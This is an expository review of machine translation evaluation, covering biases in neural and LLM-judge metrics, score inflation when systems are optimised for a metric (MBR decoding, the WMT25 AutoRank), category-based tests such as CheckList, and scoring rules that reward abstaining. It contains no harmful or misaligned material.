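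To make the results depend less on which systems were chosen, the researchers built artificial systems from existing translations. If ten systems had translated each sentence, the first artificial system received the most adequate translation of each, the second received the next most adequate, and so on. This produced ten systems that differed greatly in adequacy. They did the same for fluency and used the two sets together as a balanced setup.

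| Metric | Rank and pairwise accuracy, original setup | Rank and pairwise accuracy, balanced setup |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 XXL | 1 (0.889) | 7 (0.805) |
| MetricX-24 QE | 2 (0.888) | 4 (0.820) |
| AdequacyX (learned only from adequacy errors) | 4 (0.881) | 1 (0.847) |
| MetricX (retrained by the researchers) | 7 (0.862) | 3 (0.833) |
| FluencyX (learned only from fluency errors) | 13 (0.697) | 12 (0.676) |

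When adequacy and fluency conflicted in the original data, CometKiwi 22 XXL agreed with adequacy 78% of the time and the retrained MetricX 58%. Shayegh and colleagues conclude that a metric benefits when its bias matches that of the meta-evaluation. CometKiwi falls less, from fifth to seventh, on a measure that also accounts for how certain each difference between systems is.

AdequacyX doesn't fit this conclusion well, since it leans toward adequacy by design and still rose to first. The balanced setup corrects only for the choice of systems and keeps MQM's heavier penalties for adequacy errors. When adequacy and fluency conflicted, the total MQM score still agreed with adequacy 74% of the time, down from 86% before balancing. The results therefore show that rankings depend on which systems WMT includes, but they don't show that evenly balanced metrics would rank higher in a fair test.

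Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, give up on removing the bias because nobody knows what an unbiased selection of systems would look like. They propose that evaluators choose the balance themselves, using the parameter

β = variance of adequacy scores / (variance of adequacy scores + variance of fluency scores)

In the five datasets of the 2025 study, the average variances were 0.36 for adequacy and 0.12 for fluency, which would give a β of 0.75. To reach a different β, the new method weights some real systems more than others, while keeping the weights as equal as possible. It doesn't use artificial systems because one that always gets the best or the worst available translation is more consistent than any real system.

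As β changed, the order of the MetricX and xCOMET versions changed repeatedly for Chinese to English in 2023 but stayed largely the same for English to German in 2024. Shayegh and Kazemi picked these datasets to illustrate the two possibilities, so the results don't show which is more common. The method also can't reach a fluency-heavy balance if the systems hardly differ in fluency. Even when β is fixed, rankings still depend on which systems are selected.

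### Longer translations can lose points without getting worse

Length affects reference-free metrics even when quality does not change. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) took professionally corrected translations from English into ten languages and scored the first segment (one or two sentences) of each document, then the first two segments, and so on up to five. All six metrics gave the five-segment passages lower average scores than the single segments in every language. On a scale of 0 to 100, MetricX-24 QE's scores fell by 4.0 to 8.0 points, depending on the language. Scores from an LLM judge fell by 1.8 to 8.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 5.4 to 13.5 with the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

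Human MQM totals also get worse as a text gets longer, because each additional error adds a penalty. The researchers attribute the drop to length because they treated the translations as free of errors, but professional translations do contain mistakes. A minor error lowers the score by 4 points on this scale, so if one segment in five contained one, adding four segments would justify a drop of 3.2 points. That could account for much of the smaller declines, though not for the decline of 13.5 points.

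A second experiment compared shorter and longer translations of the same text. A language model rephrased existing translations, and two bilingual annotators per language pair checked the results. The researchers kept the 1,759 pairs of versions that both annotators judged equally good. An unbiased metric should rank the shorter version higher half the time. MetricX-24 QE did so 56.4% of the time for translations from English and 51.9% for translations into English, while CometKiwi did so 50.4% and 60.4%. A judge using Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked the longer version higher in nearly 60% of cases in both directions.

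With about 880 pairs in each direction, the figures closest to 50% could be due to chance, but those further away probably aren't. A bias toward short text may make a metric too lenient about omissions, and a bias toward long text may make it too lenient about additions, although the experiment did not test this.

### The reference may be worse than the translation

Comparing a translation with a reference makes most sense if the reference is better. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) shows that this can no longer be assumed. WMT's annotators had rated human references alongside machine translations, without treating the references as correct. A human reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year, the Japanese-to-Chinese reference came second, the English-to-Spanish one eighth, and the two English-to-German ones sixth and ninth.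 Depending on the language pair and year, between 19% and 87% of reference segments contained at least one error. A metric that measures similarity to such a reference can give a better translation a lower score.

To see whether metrics notice bad references, the researchers corrupted references in seven ways and left the translation unchanged. They counted how often a translation scored higher with the corrupted reference than with the clean one:

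| Metric | Swapped names | Reference in another language | Average of all seven types |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 98% | 0% | 15% |
| BERTScore | 95% | 0% | 15% |
| UniTE | 65% | 4% | 12% |
| XCOMET-XXL | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| MetricX-24-XXL | 23% | 14% | 7% |

Neural metrics tolerate a reference in another language, which fits the explanation about multilingual models. It is debatable whether this is a fault, since the translation is as good as before and a metric that relied mainly on the source would hardly change its score.

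The swapped names produced the most striking figures, but these should be interpreted with caution. chrF rose by an average of 43 points out of 100 when names in the reference were swapped, although a change such as replacing the painter Vicente Siso with Pablo Picasso should lower it slightly, because the name in the translation no longer matches. The rise was largest when the fewest names had changed, which suggests that the corrupted references were also closer to the translation in their other wording. If so, the test measures reliance on similar wording as well as failure to detect a wrong name. Kim and colleagues conclude that no metric detects swapped names. That is too strong for XCOMET and MetricX, which scored the translation at least as high with the clean reference as with the corrupted one about three-quarters of the time.

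Even so, bad references can change which system looks better. The researchers ranked nine translation systems. When the references contained swapped names, chrF reversed the order of six to eight of the 36 possible pairs, depending on the language, while XCOMET and MetricX reversed one to three.

Evidence from naturally occurring mistakes is weaker. For English to German in 2024, the researchers scored error-free human translations against a second human reference. XCOMET's scores averaged 0.961 when the second reference was also error-free and 0.910 when it was not. But COMETKiwi, which was not given that reference, also averaged lower on the sentences with flawed references (0.895, compared with 0.963), so those sentences were probably just harder to score.

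### Which causes could better design remove?

Length bias seems the easiest to remove, at least in MetricX-24 QE. Zhang and colleagues found few long, error-free examples in its training data, so the network could learn to associate length with errors. Larger networks did not reliably reduce the bias, but adjusting for length during training largely removed the link between length and predicted errors.

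The metrics also seem to neglect the source because of how they are trained, since related metrics that work without references can use it. Moghe and colleagues recommend training on paraphrases and penalising reliance on shared wording. Gain and colleagues want metrics to use the reference only as supporting evidence. Dropping references altogether would make untranslated text harder to detect.

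More training data raised Cometoid22's score on the wrong-language items from −0.454 to −0.319 over its three versions, but the last version still got about two-thirds of the pairs wrong.

The conflict between adequacy and fluency is different because better training cannot remove it. Scoring them separately would reveal the conflict, though someone choosing between a more accurate system and a more fluent one would still have to decide which quality matters more. But many errors in ACES don't involve this trade-off. In the Green sentence, changing 1980 back to 1970 would make the translation more accurate and no less fluent.

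## What happens when a translation system is optimised for one metric?

Optimising a translation system for one metric usually raises that metric, and people often prefer the new translations. But the score tends to rise more than the quality, and errors that the metric barely penalises can become more common. Developers can use a metric to filter the training data, to reward the model during training, or to choose among finished translations. The last use is the easiest to study because researchers can change the metric without changing the translation model.

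### Choosing a translation by MBR decoding

A translation model gives a probability to every possible translation of a sentence. Systems commonly use beam search, which looks for a highly probable translation by extending a few promising beginnings word by word. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding instead draws many translations at random from the model and keeps the one that a metric rates closest to the rest:

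y* = the candidate h in C with the highest value of (1/|S|) Σ u(x, h, s), summed over all s in S

Here x is the source sentence, C is the set of candidates, and S is the set of translations they are compared with. The metric u scores h against each s as if s were a human reference, because no reference exists when a system translates new text. C and S are often the same samples, so 100 samples require about 10,000 comparisons. The "risk" in the name is the expected loss from choosing h when another translation is right, which is lowest when the average similarity is highest.

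MBR decoding should filter out a mistake that appears in only one sample, because the mistake should make that sample less similar to the others. Whether it does depends on the metric. For example, a model might produce three translations, A, B and C, of a sentence about a bridge that opened in 1962. Based on wording alone, the metric gives A and B a similarity of 0.70, A and C 0.85, and B and C 0.80. It then deducts a fixed amount whenever two translations give different years.

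| Candidate | Average similarity to the other two, deduction of 0.04 | Average similarity, deduction of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| A: "The bridge opened for the traffic in May 1962" | 0.755 | 0.675 |
| B: "In May 1962 the bridge opened to traffic" | 0.730 | 0.650 |
| C: "The bridge opened to traffic in May 1926" | 0.785 | 0.625 |

With the small deduction, C wins even though the other two both have the right year. Its wording lies between theirs, which raises its score by more than the wrong year lowers it. A would win only if the deduction exceeded 0.10. Optimising for a metric can therefore select a translation with an error that the metric always penalises.

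### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich used MBR decoding to search for weaknesses in COMET. With 100 candidates for each sentence, there are many chances to select a translation with a mistake that COMET hardly penalises. They trained two fairly small translation networks, one for each direction between German and English, on about 5.6 million sentence pairs. They then translated roughly 1,000 sentences in each direction from WMT's 2021 test set, using the same samples both as candidates and as the translations to compare them with.

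The researchers tried BLEU, chrF++ and two versions of COMET as the metric for selecting translations. The 2020 version of COMET was trained on direct assessment scores and the 2021 version on MQM scores. A script compared the numbers in each translation with those in the source, and the names of people with those in the reference. The F1 columns below show how closely they matched, out of 100. Because the script also flagged harmless differences, such as "15:00" for "3 pm", the researchers checked the flagged numbers by hand and counted the genuine errors.

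| Selection method | Genuine number errors | Number F1, German to English | Number F1, English to German | Name F1, German to English | Name F1, English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | – | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with BLEU | 4.4% | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 4.6% | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with COMET (2020) | 7.2% | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
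| MBR with COMET (2021) | 16.6% | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |

With the 2021 version of COMET, about one number in six was wrong, nearly four times the rate with BLEU. The result for names is less consistent. The 2020 version did about as well as BLEU from German to English, but clearly worse than both lexical metrics from English to German. One translation chosen using this version changed the Algerian president's name from Tebboune to "Tebboene".

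Beam search matched more numbers than MBR decoding did with any metric. MBR decoding chose from random samples, which tend to contain more mistakes than beam search output, so part of the loss comes from the pool of candidates. But the pool was the same for every metric, so it cannot explain why MBR decoding selected more wrong numbers with COMET than with BLEU or chrF++.

A second test measured how much COMET penalises each kind of error. The researchers changed one thing in a human translation and recorded how far its average similarity to the 100 samples fell. The average fall across all changes was 0.037 for numbers, 0.068 for names and 0.232 for ordinary nouns. Replacing a whole number lowered the score by 0.064 from German to English and by 0.040 in the other direction. Scores for two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, so an acceptable change of wording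 could easily affect the score more than a wrong number.

Using random samples as references could have made COMET look worse than it is, because it is meant to compare translations with good references. When the researchers used two human references instead, COMET's penalties grew, but it still penalised changes to numbers far less than changes to nouns (0.068 against 0.360). BLEU and chrF++ penalised changes to numbers and names more than changes to nouns.

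The researchers also tried to fix the 2020 version. They added about 61,000 translations with damaged numbers or names to its roughly 640,000 training examples, and lowered the human score of each damaged translation by a penalty. With the largest of the three penalties they tried, number F1 rose from 90.3 to 92.7 from German to English, and from 89.1 to 90.2 from English to German. This was better than chrF++ from German to English, but worse than both lexical metrics from English to German. COMET still lowered its score too little when a single digit changed, and adding more synthetic examples didn't help. The researchers suspect that the language model underneath COMET represents different numbers very similarly, which later training may not undo.

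Retraining changed COMET's average correlation with human scores for whole systems by no more than 0.006. A developer who watched only that correlation would have seen almost no sign that the metric now handled numbers better.

Both COMET versions are now old, and the translation networks were small even for 2022, so the error rates are weak evidence about current systems. The experiment still shows that changing only the metric used for selection can change how often a particular error occurs.

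### When one metric both selects and evaluates

Amrhein and Sennrich found the wrong numbers in the translations because they checked them with something other than COMET. Developers sometimes select translations with a metric and then report the same metric's score as evidence of quality. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this metric interference, and they also use the term when the second metric is only related to the first.

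They used Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialised in translation, to produce 20 candidates for each sentence in WMT's 2023 test set. The baseline was greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word or piece of a word. These are the results from English to Chinese, where the effects were strongest:

| Decoding | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | COMETKiwi | MetricX (lower is better) |
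|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |
| MBR with BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 | 1.43 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |

Selecting translations with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points but lowered chrF by 3.48. According to earlier research on how score differences relate to human judgement, when COMET rises this much, people normally agree that the new system is better more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues think this figure is too high when COMET was also used to choose the translations. COMETKiwi and MetricX scores also improved, but the score from BLEURT, another neural metric, got slightly worse.

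These averages alone can't show whether the translations improved. The fall in chrF might mean that the translations were worse, or only that they used different words from the reference. The researchers therefore looked at individual translations. They first compared greedy outputs from the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Tower, where the improvement didn't come from using a metric to select translations. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of the translations.

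When the improvement came from selecting translations by COMET, COMET and chrF agreed on about 63% of translations. On roughly 33%, COMET rose while chrF fell. Where chrF did not change, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average. The disagreement between the two metrics' averages therefore came from a minority of the translations.

Selecting translations with BLEURT similarly distorted COMET's scores, though less strongly. COMET's average fell slightly, but by less than its usual relationship with chrF would predict. Evaluating with a different metric therefore doesn't guarantee a fair result if both metrics were trained on similar data and have similar weaknesses.

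Comparison with human scores showed the same distortion. On WMT's 2024 English-to-Chinese data, the researchers compared four systems with GPT-4, which had the best human score, and with a Tower system that used COMET to select its translations. For a given difference in human score, the Tower system's advantage in COMET score was larger than GPT-4's.

The same problem occurs when the metric is an LLM judge. Selecting Chinese-to-English translations with the judge Prometheus 2 raised their average Prometheus 2 rating from 3.54 to 4.06, but lowered their COMET score from 81.58 to 80.78 and their chrF score from 49.80 to 46.99.

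Interference was weaker when metrics were used only to filter the training data. The researchers trained small Gemma models on 80,000 sentence pairs selected from 10 million using COMETKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX. On each metric, the model trained on that metric's selection scored highest. But the model trained on COMETKiwi's selection beat one trained on random pairs on every metric, including chrF and BLEU. Filtering therefore seems to have helped, although the scores couldn't show which filter was best.

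### Can the inflated score be corrected?

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST. It estimates how COMET's scores normally relate to those of other metrics, using translations from a system that no metric has influenced. For the affected system, it discards the actual COMET score and predicts a new one from the other metrics. If COMET gives a translation 90 but the other metrics' scores usually accompany a COMET score of 86, the corrected score is 86.

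The main version learns from chrF, COMETKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX using a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It needs no human ratings, but someone has to know which metric interfered and find suitable translations from unaffected systems.

The researchers tested MINTADJUST on 11 language pairs from WMT 2024. One entrant, Tower-v2, had used COMET to select its translations. It came first in every language pair on automatic metrics, but not in human evaluation. The researchers used soft pairwise accuracy to measure how well each metric agreed with people about pairs of systems. Over all comparisons involving Tower-v2, MINTADJUST scored 0.8278 and unadjusted COMET scored 0.8277.

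The correction did better than COMET in comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scoring 0.6846 against 0.6775, but this is weak evidence because there were only 32 such comparisons. Switching to xCOMET or MetricX did not help, as they scored 0.6476 and 0.6522.

A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from more systems reached 0.8656 over all comparisons. But it was the best of 18 variants that the researchers tried on the same test data. Using only reference-based metrics also raised a simple average of the metrics' scores from 0.8190 to 0.8457, so much of the gain did not come from the correction.

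MINTADJUST also relies on metrics that may themselves be partly inflated, as the researchers acknowledge. If none of those metrics penalises a wrong number in a translation, the corrected score won't either.

### First with AutoRank, lower with people

Before the 2025 competition, WMT's organisers announced that a panel of LLM judges would produce the automatic ranking, to minimise metric bias (WMT, 2025). *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warned that the ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose their output.

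Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe how the ranking, called AutoRank, worked. For most languages it combined five scores:

- GEMBA-ESA, a prompt for LLM judges, run separately with GPT-4.1 and Command A
- MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL and XCOMET-XL, two neural metrics that use a reference where one exists
- CometKiwi-XL, a reference-free neural metric

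For each metric, the organisers subtracted the median system's score and divided by the distance between the best system and the one at the 25th percentile. This kept a few very bad systems from compressing the differences among the others. They then averaged the results and rescaled the averages to run from 1 (best) to the number of systems (worst), so a system with an AutoRank of 4 is not necessarily in fourth place. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, AutoRank used only chrF++.

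Tencent's 7-billion-parameter model, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first on AutoRank in every language pair except English to Bhojpuri, but the human results in the table below were different. The ranks include the human translation in every pair except English to Italian, and a range means that neighbouring systems' scores from the raters were too close to rank reliably. Most scores run from 0 to 100, but English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese use MQM, where scores closer to zero are better.

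| Language pair | Shy's AutoRank | Shy's human rank | Shy's human score | Best system's human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean | 1.0 | 1–3 | −2.5 | −2.5 (Shy) |
| English to Italian | 1.0 | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| English to Czech | 1.0 | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| English to Russian | 1.0 | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 1.0 | 2–3 | 91.8 | 92.9 |
| English to Chinese | 1.0 | 2–4 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
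| English to Serbian | 1.0 | 2–4 | 92.2 | 94.2 |
| Japanese to Chinese | 1.0 | 3–7 | −6.1 | −4.4 |
| English to Ukrainian | 1.0 | 4–5 | 88.4 | 90.3 |
| Czech to German | 1.0 | 4–7 | 87.2 | 90.7 |
| English to Icelandic | 1.0 | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | 1.0 | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| English to Maasai | 1.0 | 6 | 4.8 | 9.8 |
| English to Japanese | 1.0 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |
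| English to Bhojpuri | 11.5 | 19 | 1.7 | 94.9 |

Kocmi and colleagues say that Shy performed considerably worse than the top-rated systems, which is true for Japanese, Icelandic, Estonian and especially Egyptian Arabic. But in eight of the 14 language pairs scored from 0 to 100, Shy was less than four points behind the best system. Among systems with published weights and no more than 20 billion parameters, it was the best in ten pairs. Google's much more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall.

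The human scores have errors too. A translation researcher re-annotated 40 of the Serbian documents and found nonexistent words that the official raters had missed, and correct passages that they had marked as wrong. In the new annotation, Gemini was still clearly ahead, while Shy was about as good as GPT-4.1 and the human translation.

Egyptian Arabic is the clearest example of AutoRank missing an error. Human raters gave the four systems with the best AutoRanks scores below 4 out of 100. They gave GPT-4.1 a score of 77.0, although its AutoRank was worse, at 6.7. The organisers report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used across the Arab world, when the task asked for Egyptian. They think reference-free metrics would probably miss this because most of them don't take the target language as an input.

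A system can make this error without being optimised for metrics. An online translation service and AyaExpanse-8B, a general language model that the organisers simply prompted, scored 1.7 and 2.0 on Egyptian Arabic. So the blind spot can explain why using the wrong variety did so little harm to Shy's AutoRank result, but not why Shy used it.

The organisers also used AutoRank to choose which systems people would evaluate. They took the eight top-ranked systems in the size-limited category and added the highest-ranked of the rest until they had about 18 per language pair. For Egyptian Arabic this left out 19 systems, some of which may have been better than those that people rated.

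### Did the metrics cause Shy's fall?

According to Kocmi and colleagues, Shy was trained on rewards from XCOMET-XXL and from the language model DeepSeek V3 with a GEMBA prompt. The training used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that generates several outputs for each input and reinforces those with above-average rewards. AutoRank contained a smaller version of XCOMET and two other GEMBA judges. The organisers say this overlap may explain the difference between the rankings.

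That explanation fits what Pombal and colleagues found about related metrics. Other systems also fell in the human ranking, and at least some had used metrics in training or to choose their output. But WMT did not test a version of Shy trained without these rewards, so we don't know how much of its AutoRank was due to them. The rewards also probably don't explain why Shy came first on chrF++ for Maasai, since the organisers do not list that metric among them. However, Maasai is unusual because even the human translation scored below 10.

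Command A offers a rough comparison. The organisers tested the general model, and a team entered a version called CommandA-WMT, with further training and MBR decoding. People rated both in eight language pairs:

| Language pair | AutoRank, Command A | AutoRank, CommandA-WMT | Human score, Command A | Human score, CommandA-WMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
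| English to Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| English to Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| English to Korean | 6.0 | 2.9 | −4.7 | −4.3 |
| English to Maasai | 7.9 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Czech to German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

AutoRank improved in all eight pairs, and the human score improved in six. The human score's gains were clear for Czech and both Ukrainian pairs, where the two versions' ranges of human ranks don't overlap. For German, the human score fell slightly but measurably. For Egyptian Arabic, it fell by more than half, although AutoRank improved greatly. The new version differed in its training as well as its decoding, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a metric. But it shows that a system can improve in most languages and become much worse in one while its automatic score rises in all.

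### People often like metric-guided translations

Optimising for a metric is hard to reject because people often like the results. As Amrhein and Sennrich note, Freitag and colleagues found in 2022 that people preferred translations selected by MBR decoding with BLEURT to beam search output, provided the translation model was good enough. Pombal and colleagues cite several studies from 2022 and 2023 in which human evaluators consistently favoured metric-guided decoding over greedy decoding or random sampling.

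At WMT 2025, eleven teams reported using MBR decoding, and nine mentioned using reference-free metrics separately. Human raters ranked Algharb, which used both, first for English to Chinese, with a score of 88.4 against 82.1 for the human translation. For English to Ukrainian, it shared the top rank with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Wenyiil, which also used both methods. The Chinese result is less certain than it looks, because the correlation between different raters' scores on the same translations was only 0.23.

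The human preference studies don't contradict Amrhein and Sennrich's finding about wrong numbers, because an overall rating can rise while one kind of error gets worse. They would contradict it only if they had counted number errors separately and found no increase.

The extent of the optimisation may also matter. MBR decoding can choose only among translations the model already produces, often 20 to 100 of them. Reinforcement learning changes the model, so it can make a rare behaviour common if that behaviour is highly rewarded. Pombal and colleagues cite research in which models trained to score well on BLEURT produced absurd translations with high BLEURT scores.

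### Human evaluation for every system

For the 2026 competition, WMT stopped using automatic scores to decide which systems people would evaluate. Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced that people would evaluate every system, though WMT (2026) allowed the organisers to leave out obviously broken systems and, if there were extremely many entries, the worst ones in the category without size limits. The organisers also decided not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking.

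To make this affordable, they planned to choose which translations to rate as the evaluation went along, instead of fixing the whole sample in advance. They also planned a contrastive method, in which raters compare translations of the same text. In the November conference programme, as listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026), the results report is subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

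Under the new rules, a high automatic score no longer helps a system reach the human raters. But teams still need to choose between translations before the deadline, and WMT's human ratings come afterwards. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, generated a pool of candidates by repeatedly asking a language model for refinements. They then had LLM judges compare the candidates in pairs and chose the one with the most votes. In their tests on the 2025 data, this clearly beat scoring each candidate separately.

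Comparing candidate translations directly may help judges notice differences they would miss if they scored each one separately. But if the judges don't care whether a translation is in Egyptian or Modern Standard Arabic, the difference won't affect their votes, no matter how many rounds they hold.

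## What do category tests show about AI systems with high overall scores?

An AI system with a high overall score can fail nearly every example of one kind. Researchers have found such failures in systems that translate, classify text, answer questions and write code. Goodhart's law explains a failure only if someone optimised the system for the score. If people used the score only to measure the system, the average may have hidden a weakness that optimisation did not cause.

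### Translation systems and sentence structure

By 2017, neural networks were overtaking phrase-based translation systems, which assemble a translation from short phrases found in earlier translations. To find out which weaknesses the new systems had overcome, Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017), in *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, wrote 108 short English sentences whose closest French equivalents have a different structure. For example, "John misses Mary" becomes "Mary manque à John", with the names swapped.

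Each sentence tests one difficulty, and at least three sentences cover each difficulty. Three bilingual native speakers of French answered one yes-or-no question about each translation. For "The repeated calls from his mother should have alerted us", the question was whether the French verb agreed with its subject. Mistakes elsewhere in the translation didn't count. The questions were easy enough that all three speakers gave the same answer for almost 90% of the translations.

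Google's production system did best, but it passed only 68% of the time. The researchers also trained three systems of their own and compared their results with BLEU scores on an ordinary WMT test set:

| Comparison | Gain in BLEU | Gain on the challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based system, before and after adding a model trained on extra French text | 2.3 points | 1 percentage point |
| The better phrase-based system and the neural system | 0.4 points | 21 percentage points |

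The test has 108 sentences, so one percentage point is about one sentence. The extra French text probably helped the phrase-based system choose more natural French wording, which BLEU rewards, without teaching it how English structures map onto French ones. The second comparison may exaggerate the neural system's lead, because the researchers had known weaknesses of phrase-based systems in mind when they chose some of the sentences.

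Goodhart's law may have played a small part here. Isabelle and colleagues tuned the phrase-based systems with batch lattice MIRA, which developers normally use to raise BLEU scores, but trained the neural system to predict human translations. The phrase-based systems' BLEU scores could therefore have overstated their quality. But the two kinds of system differ in so many other ways that we can't tell from this comparison whether that happened.

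Isabelle and colleagues also mention Rico Sennrich's 2016 finding that a character-level translation model handled unfamiliar words better than its predecessors but made new grammatical errors. Sennrich used contrastive pairs, checking whether the model gave the correct translation a higher probability than the incorrect one. Isabelle and colleagues preferred to judge actual output, since a model can rank such a pair correctly and still make the error when it translates.

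Translation systems are far better now, but category tests still find gaps. At WMT in 2025, six test suites examined particular difficulties, and leading systems failed on non-standard input, terminology and gender agreement. Some entrants had used metrics in training or to choose their output, so optimising for those metrics may have contributed to the failures. But the suites test finished systems, so they can't show whether a gender agreement error came from that optimisation or from the system never having learned the rule.

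### Sentiment models that misread "not"

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed an idea from software engineering, where testers check what a program does in many specific situations without looking at its code. Their method, CheckList, is a grid. Each row is a capability, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and each column is a type of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with a known answer. A model that classifies sentiment should not call "The food is not poor" negative.
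- An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as the name of a city, and checks that the prediction stays the same.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a message to an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

The last two types don't need labeled examples, because they compare a model's predictions before and after a change to the input. Testers can produce many examples quickly with templates. A tester can write "I didn't love the food", list alternatives for the negation, the verb and the noun, and have software generate every combination.

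The researchers tested sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in 2019, along with two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. The research models had accuracies of 92.7% and 94.8% on SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset. These are some of the failure rates, in percent:

| Example of the test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The company is Australian" (neutral) | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
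| "I despised that aircraft" (negative) | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Cuba replaced by Canada (no change) | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| "The food is not poor" (positive or neutral) | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" (positive or neutral) | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." (negative) | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 54.8 |

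All three commercial services recognised plainly positive or negative adjectives most of the time, but they nearly always failed when a negation came at the end of a sentence. RoBERTa handled those sentences much better but did far worse than the commercial services on neutral statements. The gap on neutral statements is partly due to the test, because SST-2 has only positive and negative labels and the researchers had to count a prediction as neutral if the probability of a positive label was between one third and two thirds.

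A second task gives a cleaner comparison. BERT and RoBERTa had to decide whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. Their accuracies on the standard dataset were almost identical, at 91.1% and 91.3%, but their failure rates on the category tests were not:

| Pair of questions | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's life before and after becoming an agent (different) | 100.0% | 0.0% |
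| Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm, or after 10pm? (different) | 98.0% | 34.4% |
| Is someone an advisor, or did they use to be one? (different) | 61.8% | 96.8% |
| How to become biased, or not biased (different) | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| How to become more optimistic, or less pessimistic (same) | 69.4% | 100.0% |

The accuracies alone gave no reason to prefer either model for questions about time. But the extreme failure rates don't measure a whole capability. The examples in each test follow a similar pattern, so a single quirk can produce a failure rate of 0% or 100%. RoBERTa got every "before becoming" pair right but failed about a third of the pairs about eating.

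The two research models were closer to being optimised for their score than the commercial ones, since their developers trained them on examples from the datasets that supplied the accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that such a test set often has the same biases as the training data. If few training sentences end in "but it wasn't", few test sentences will either, so a model can get them wrong and lose almost no accuracy. But the results don't show that training for accuracy made any model worse at negation, so they are better evidence of hidden weaknesses than of Goodhart's law. Outsiders who can only send text to the commercial services can't tell what the companies optimised them for.

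The team behind a commercial sentiment model used CheckList and found new bugs that it could fix, even though it had already tested the model extensively. In another trial, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

### When does a guess pay?

Large language models can answer far harder questions than those models could, but accuracy, the usual way of scoring them, has its own flaw. It is the share of questions a model answers correctly, so "I don't know" counts the same as a wrong answer. If a model has a probability p of being right, it scores p points on average by answering and zero by abstaining, so guessing gives a higher average score whenever p is above zero.

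Suppose a model is certain of 60 answers out of 100 and has a one-in-four chance of getting each of the others right. If it always answers, it gets about 70 right and 30 wrong. If it abstains when unsure, it gets 60 right and none wrong. The first policy scores ten points higher on accuracy, despite producing 30 false statements.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score from answering is

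p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so a model should answer when its confidence is above the threshold and abstain when it is below. The person setting the test can choose t according to how much harm a false answer would do. For a model that is 60% sure, the choice makes a large difference:

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score from answering at 60% confidence |
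|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy alone) | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

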